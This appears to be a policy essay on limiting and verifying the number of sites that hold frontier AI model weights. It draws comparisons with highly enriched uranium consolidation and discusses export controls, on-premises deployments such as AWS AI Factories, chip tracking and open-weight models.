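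The main difficulty is how often updates must be exchanged, not how large they are. One update for a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2 terabytes, which a courier could carry in a pocket, but ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds or minutes. The draft mentions daily deliveries as a speculative possibility for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and the task force invites better ideas.

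Research slows down inside an enclave too. Thiergart and colleagues would forbid interactive programming there and require staff to test and sign all code before running it. They would also require two authorised people to be present at all times. A researcher who now tries an idea in ten minutes might wait days for approval. Developers can limit the slowdown by doing early experiments on smaller models and reserving the enclave for work that needs the full weights. This is consistent with Nevo's view that the strictest rules would affect only small groups.

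Rules about where data may go can also keep a site open. Some governments and customers require that personal or confidential information stay in a particular country. If the rule covers only storage, the developer can keep the records there and process requests elsewhere. If it also covers processing, the model has to run inside the country, so the weights must be there too. Several customers in that country could still share one well-protected site.

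### How an outsider could check the number of sites

An auditor would start with the developer's list of sites and look for evidence of others. Cloud bills show where the developer rents accelerators, network records show large transfers, and searches of storage systems can find files of about the right size. If all copies are encrypted and one key service unlocks them, that service's records should identify every machine that has received the key. The auditor also needs lists of administrator accounts to see which buildings count as one site.

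Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a harder case, in which governments check each other's AI projects and expect well-resourced attempts to cheat. They propose tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. They would need permission to enter, but no new technology.

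Future chips might instead prove their location remotely, by answering signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 kilometres from the server. The method could show the chip's general area without revealing the exact building. It fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think current chips would need better protection against tampering.

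Tracking chips works better for finding where a model runs than where it is stored. Serving millions of people takes thousands of accelerators, which are expensive and come from few manufacturers, but a stored copy of the trillion-parameter model fits on a single portable disk. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a promising alternative for monitoring deployed models is to combine strong security, which prevents weights from leaving a data centre, with close monitoring of that data centre. If the monitoring is meant to count copies, it should begin during training, before anyone can take a copy elsewhere.

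Staff interviews and whistleblower protections could help in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective for a wide range of claims. An engineer may know about a forgotten test server that isn't on any list, but a copy that one employee made in secret would probably escape this check too.

### Why deletion is harder to prove than removal

A shipment of uranium is measured when it leaves and again when it arrives, and the two measurements should agree. Inspectors can also compare the total with records of what the supplier sent. Those records can be incomplete, as the overlooked British fuel in Venezuela showed, but a kilogram that has arrived in South Carolina is no longer in Caracas.

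Inspectors can weigh uranium removed from one site when it arrives at another, but deleting a file leaves nothing comparable to measure. An inspector can confirm that a particular disk no longer holds the weights, but not that nobody copied them beforehand. Even checking the disk takes care, because an ordinary delete command often removes only the file's index entry and leaves the data in place until something overwrites it. Automatic backups may also contain copies that nobody intended to keep.

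Encryption offers a better method if the developer prepares for it in advance. The developer can encrypt each site's copies with a separate key that never leaves protected hardware there, and later destroy that hardware in front of witnesses. Every copy encrypted with that key then becomes unusable, including backups that nobody has found. This proves that the site no longer has usable weights only if the hardware kept the key secret and no unencrypted copy ever existed. A developer that installed the weights without this protection cannot provide that proof afterwards.

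Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Moving the work to other models does not delete any weights left on classified servers. Someone has to find and erase those copies and their backups, and unless Anthropic's staff have the clearances to inspect the networks, the company would have to rely on the government's word that the copies are gone.

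## Policy and market evidence: who would agree to hold fewer copies

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models from every customer within hours, but did not ask the company to move or delete any weights. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on 12 June that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In the letter, he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the restriction, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

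Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model. Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity work. It called the export-control order disproportionate but complied the same night. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company switched the models off for everyone instead of sorting customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

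The government relaxed the order in a second letter, two weeks after the first, that let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards.

Reddie points out that export law deals with things that cross borders, whereas the weights of the leading American models stay in the United States and people abroad use them over a network. The order would have worked the same way whether Anthropic kept its weights in two data centres or 200, so it did not reduce the number of places where a thief could find them. The order does show that a developer will give up revenue overnight when a government threatens it with penalties. No uranium holder in the case histories moved nearly as fast, but Anthropic had nothing to ship and could restore the service whenever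 the government let it.

Foreign governments noticed how easily Washington had done this. At the G7 summit that month, French President Macron warned that an American "switch" would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

### Copies in customers' buildings

By December 2026, Anthropic's weights were going to more sites. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through its AI Factories, clusters of servers that AWS installs and manages. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) names the Turkish bank Akbank as an early user. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, according to *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter,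 2026). The customer provides the building, electricity and cooling, and AWS usually takes three to six months to install the servers.

The main customers are banks, hospitals and governments whose rules restrict where their data may go. An AI Factory keeps their questions and the model's answers on the premises, but AWS still manages the servers through one of its ordinary cloud regions. According to Business Quarter, customers do not operate the models independently. If AWS had to end the service, Akbank would still have the servers in its building but probably no usable model. The arrangement meets a rule about where data must stay but leaves the customer as dependent on an American supplier as before.

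Each AI Factory is at least partly a new site for a thief to target. AWS runs it to the same standards as its own cloud, but the customer owns the building and decides who can enter it. AWS also promises "zero operator access", meaning its staff cannot see the customer's data. This protects Akbank from AWS but does not necessarily protect Anthropic's weights from a dishonest technician at the customer's building.

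Anthropic lets customers choose from its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but offers Fable in only a few regions. A developer that accepts many sites can still limit how many hold its most capable model, which makes the other sites less attractive targets.

### The 2025 export rule for weights

The United States once adopted a rule about where companies could keep closed weights abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, published this rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. According to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, officials wanted to keep the most advanced models away from adversaries who might use them for chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance.

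BIS (2025) required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. It would normally refuse one if the recipient was based outside the United States and 18 partners, mostly close allies. Companies from those countries could use an exception and send weights almost anywhere without a licence, apart from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, but only to a data centre that met detailed security conditions:

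- The weights had to be on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data.
- An outside assessor had to certify the data centre's security every year.
- The site needed round-the-clock patrols, or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- The operator had to check the staff and run a programme to detect insider threats.

Another condition dealt with theft over the network. If a connection's permitted data rate was high enough to carry the weights out within six months, the connection could accept only a narrow set of requests, such as running the model. For a 1-terabyte model, that limit is about 63 kilobytes a second. The server in the earlier example, which sends out 40 kilobytes a second, would have fallen below it, but two such servers behind one connection would have exceeded it.

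The rule set no maximum number of sites. Its conditions resemble the IAEA guidelines for protecting HEU, under which a country may have any number of stores if each has the right guards and barriers. The risk calculations suggest that requiring security at each site is a sensible start, because most of the benefit comes from eliminating weak sites. However, a company that kept its weights in a poorly defended American data centre needed no licence, because it was not exporting them.

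BIS also had to decide which models were dangerous enough to cover. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) in training, and Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the agency did not believe any model had yet reached it. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published one. The threshold would therefore have risen whenever someone released a better open-weight model. Controls on 90 percent enriched uranium, by contrast, would not loosen if some of it became publicly available.

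The companies never had to comply, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). A trade group had complained that the rule would fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology, and Nvidia had said that it would do nothing for security. Because these complaints were mainly about chips, the rule's failure is poor evidence that developers would refuse to protect weights abroad. It is also unknown whether the cost of complying would have led them to close any sites.

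BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026. The replacement removes the control on weights and the special authorisation for approved data centres (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), and focuses instead on who uses advanced chips. A foreign data centre now counts as restricted if it provides companies based in China or another embargoed country with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a restricted data centre.

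The new rule may face a legal challenge. BIS used to say that renting out computing power was outside its authority. It had supported a bill to extend that authority, but Congress has not passed it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it is unclear whether the agency can impose every part of the rule under existing law.

The United States therefore has no general export rule written for closed weights. It can still send a developer an individual order, as it did in June, but an unexpected order gives companies no reason to plan for fewer or safer sites.

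### Which uranium incentives carry over

Reactor operators accepted low-enriched fuel because their reactors kept running. A company that runs a model locally for convenience or speed will likewise probably accept hosted access. Hosted access has already proved unsuitable for customers of AWS AI Factories, who want a local model because they cannot send their data away. A shared site in their own country might suit them better. AWS offers AI Factories to approved groups of organisations as well as to single customers, so five banks under the same regulator could use one site instead of five. The banks would have to trust that their data is kept separate, and the regulator would have to accept that the data leaves each bank's building.

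Strict security rules led many American operators to give up HEU because guarding it cost more than it was worth to them. AI developers could give up small deployments for the same reason, since much of the cost of guards and annual certification is the same for a small site as for a large one. In the earlier example, a developer had four data centres with 24,000 accelerators each and 20 with 200 each. If an accelerator earns $2 an hour, a small site earns about $3.5 million a year and a large one about $420 million. Annual security costs of $2 million per site would take more than half of the small site's revenue but only about 0.5 percent of the large one's. These figures are invented, but any fixed cost would take a larger share of revenue at a small site. The incentive fails when the customer is happy to pay for security, as a bank might be, or when a government guards the site at its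 own expense, as Russia does for many of its institutes.

Developers have more control over their customers than most uranium suppliers had. A critical assembly uses the same fuel for life, but a customer with a year-old model will soon want a newer one. The developer could offer the next model only over a network or at shared sites. The customer might then switch to a competitor, which may be easy because AWS will supply both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on customers' premises. Isotope producers also risked losing customers to competitors if they switched to LEU first, so they had reason to wait for each other. A rule that bound every developer would remove the problem, but the only American rule of that kind is no longer in force.

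Governments that control the supply of chips could also require buyers to protect weights better. In March 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that it wanted buyers of very large numbers of accelerators to invest in American AI infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates had already agreed to invest a dollar in that infrastructure for every dollar it spent on AI at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The department's proposal also included security assurances from foreign governments and possible inspections. The Emirati agreement shows that some buyers will accept demanding terms for chips, though so far Washington has focused more on investment than on reducing the number of copies.

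Paying owners to give up HEU worked when they no longer used it. At the $25,000 per kilogram that Bunn and Harrell proposed, 25 kilograms would bring $625,000, which the small AI site earns in about nine weeks, so buying out profitable deployments would be expensive. Idle copies would be cheap to buy out, but a developer can delete them itself at almost no cost, and the buyer could not be sure that the seller had kept no other copy. Public money would do more if it were spent on building a well-protected shared site or moving a university's research there.

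Prestige seems likely to persuade mainly developers to hold fewer copies. A company that wants a reputation for caution could promise to keep its most capable model at a few sites and let an auditor check, much as leaders announced removals at the nuclear security summits. A bank gains no prestige by announcing that it has no copy of Claude. For many governments, prestige is a reason to want copies, because they consider having AI in their own country a sign of national strength, as some institute directors did with HEU.

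None of this is likely to persuade a government that wants a model no foreigner can switch off. South Africa refused to sell its ingots partly because it considered keeping them a right, and money could not change that. An AI company's promise never to cut off a foreign customer would not be enough, because the events of June showed that the company's own government can overrule it. A copy in an AI Factory would not be enough either, since AWS still manages it. The reliable options for such a government are to train its own model or download one.

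### How soon the same capability becomes public

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. That same month, American government evaluators judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

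In July the same evaluators compared another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with Claude Opus 4.6, which The National Law Review describes as about six months older. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the releases were closer to four months apart. Analysts may disagree about the lag partly because some count up to the day a model is released and others to the day it is tested.

All these estimates count from a closed model's release, so a thief who steals the model before then gets a longer lead. If the developer tests a model internally for three months and open-weight models match it four months after release, a thief who steals it on the first day of testing is seven months ahead of the public. Consolidation is therefore most valuable for unreleased models and for models such as Mythos 5 that only a few institutions may use. These models are also the easiest to keep at a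 few sites, because they have few users.

A lead of several months can still allow great harm, because someone with a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could exploit them before defenders have a similar model to find and repair them. But the short lead limits how much a customer or government should be willing to sacrifice, since a deployment may last for years while each model in it is ahead of public ones for perhaps four to eight months.

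The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. The Chinese companies that release most of the leading open-weight models could stop, either to make more money or because their government told them to. Stolen weights would then stay valuable for longer.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because every request went through servers it could control. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can remove the file from its website, but this doesn't delete the copies other people have already downloaded. If a million people had downloaded a model and 99.99 percent of them agreed to delete it, a hundred people would still have copies, and any of them could put the model back online.

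Altered versions make a recall harder because they have different names and slightly different weights, so a search for the original file would miss them. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the basis of about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Download totals don't show how many separate copies exist, because people and automated systems download the same file repeatedly, and nobody has a list of who still has one. The United States could bring HEU back from Venezuela decades after exporting its share of the fuel because the material had stayed in one known building.

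### Distillation and independent training

Distillation is cheap compared with training a frontier model. If a rival collects 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each at $10 per million tokens, it pays $100,000. The rival still needs a capable model of its own to train on the answers, and that model will not gain all of the original's abilities. Developers can look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of queries, but a patient rival can spread its queries across many accounts. Closing sites does not prevent distillation, because the rival uses the same service as everyone else.

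A government or company with enough chips and skilled staff can also train a model from scratch. The Chinese results suggest that the best of these developers match American performance within about four to eight months, although outsiders cannot tell how much of this comes from distillation. Theft saves such a developer months and a great deal of money. A terrorist group cannot train a frontier model, so it must steal one or wait until somebody publishes one. Keeping copies at fewer sites would delay both the developer and the group, but the group has less chance of breaking into a well-run data centre and would probably wait for publication.

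### Are weights like fissile material?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the broadest case for securing weights. It argues that even rival states share an interest in keeping terrorists away from AI that could help them make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. It proposes protecting weights, closely tracking advanced chips and adding safeguards against misuse. This approach is easier to accept than most arms control proposals because it does not require governments to trust each other or slow down their own AI work. The case is strongest for a model that would let an unskilled person cause mass deaths, because a single leak could then be irreversible.

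AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no ingredient like enriched uranium that a few countries can deny to everyone else. Nuclear export controls work as a cartel, and a cartel fails when outsiders can get the product elsewhere. Knowledge of how to train models spreads, methods become more efficient, and AI companies want as many customers as possible.

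This is a good objection to any plan for keeping an ability secret permanently. It is weaker against protecting a particular set of weights, which outsiders cannot get elsewhere until someone leaks or matches them. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls can gain time. With a lag of four to eight months, protecting weights also gains time, and protecting a few sites costs far less than policing the whole technology.

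Irma Arguello, of the nonproliferation foundation NPSGlobal, is more concerned about publication than theft. In *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, she calls weights the "fissile core" of AI and argues for protecting them, because publishing them transfers operational power to anyone who wants it, with no means of stopping misuse. The comparison is apt mainly because control over weights ends once they are released.

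A fissile core is useful for very little except a weapon, whereas the same model weights can write software, answer a bank's customers and help plan an attack. AI Frontiers makes this its first objection to the nuclear comparison. Restricting a technology with so many uses causes much greater losses, mostly for people who would never have done any harm. Reducing the number of sites that hold the weights meets this objection better than banning access would, because customers can keep using the model over a network and most of them lose little.

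The article also argues that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes it hard to set a threshold like 20 percent enrichment, as BIS's moving threshold shows. But a developer can do without a universal threshold by ranking its own models and giving the strictest protection to whichever is most capable at the time.

AI Frontiers favours international standards, like those for civil aviation and telecommunications, over an agency modelled on the IAEA. A common standard for storing weights would fit that approach. It could require a list of storage sites and regular break-in tests without requiring anyone to agree that AI is like a nuclear weapon.

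### Controlling chips instead

The November 2026 rule reflects a view that governments should control chips, which are easier to track than files, and worry less about weights. A country without enough chips cannot train a frontier model or run a stolen one for millions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, although they would protect weights as well.

AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite the controls. It also predicts that Chinese manufacturers will eventually catch up and that better methods will reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. These points suggest that chip controls slow a rival but don't stop it, though the delay may still be worth the trouble.

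Chip controls do much less against a thief who wants to run one copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example. Those 16 chips have about 2 percent of the computing power at which the new American rule applies, and a criminal group might rent them or buy them second-hand. The group could not serve many users, but it might not need to. Chip controls are better suited to limiting large projects by rival states, so there is still a reason to reduce the number of places where someone can steal weights.

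### Dependence, power and outside research

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and others signed a public letter in favour of open weights. According to Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, the letter mainly argues that leadership depends on spreading AI's abilities through the economy. The article adds that a customer with its own copy of a model can keep it unchanged for years, decide where its data goes and switch providers if the price rises.

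If a few companies have all the best models, they and their governments can decide who else may use them and on what terms. This happened with the June order, at least to companies outside the United States. Some customers are already responding. In mid-2026, Chinese models, most of them open, handled about 61 percent of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models. OpenRouter's users choose partly on price and do not represent all businesses. But *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data, which leads some of them to open models.

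Some of the signatories benefit from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them, and Mistral has built much of its reputation on publishing models. That does not make their argument wrong, but it applies more to closed models in general than to the number of sites. A developer that moves its weights from ten data centres to two has as much power over its customers as before. The concern about power matters if both remaining sites are in one country, because that country's government can then shut off everyone else more easily. Placing one of them in an allied country would reduce this danger, but would require dealing with a second legal system and perhaps hiring a second set of staff.

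Limiting copies may also weaken safety by keeping outside researchers away from the weights. Researchers who can download a model can test its security independently and publish what they find, but they need the developer's permission to study a closed model. The developer could admit outsiders to a secure site, but it might choose those least likely to embarrass it. Many studies can use an open-weight model a few months behind the newest ones, and researchers who need the newest weights could work at the developer's site under a contract that protects their right to publish.
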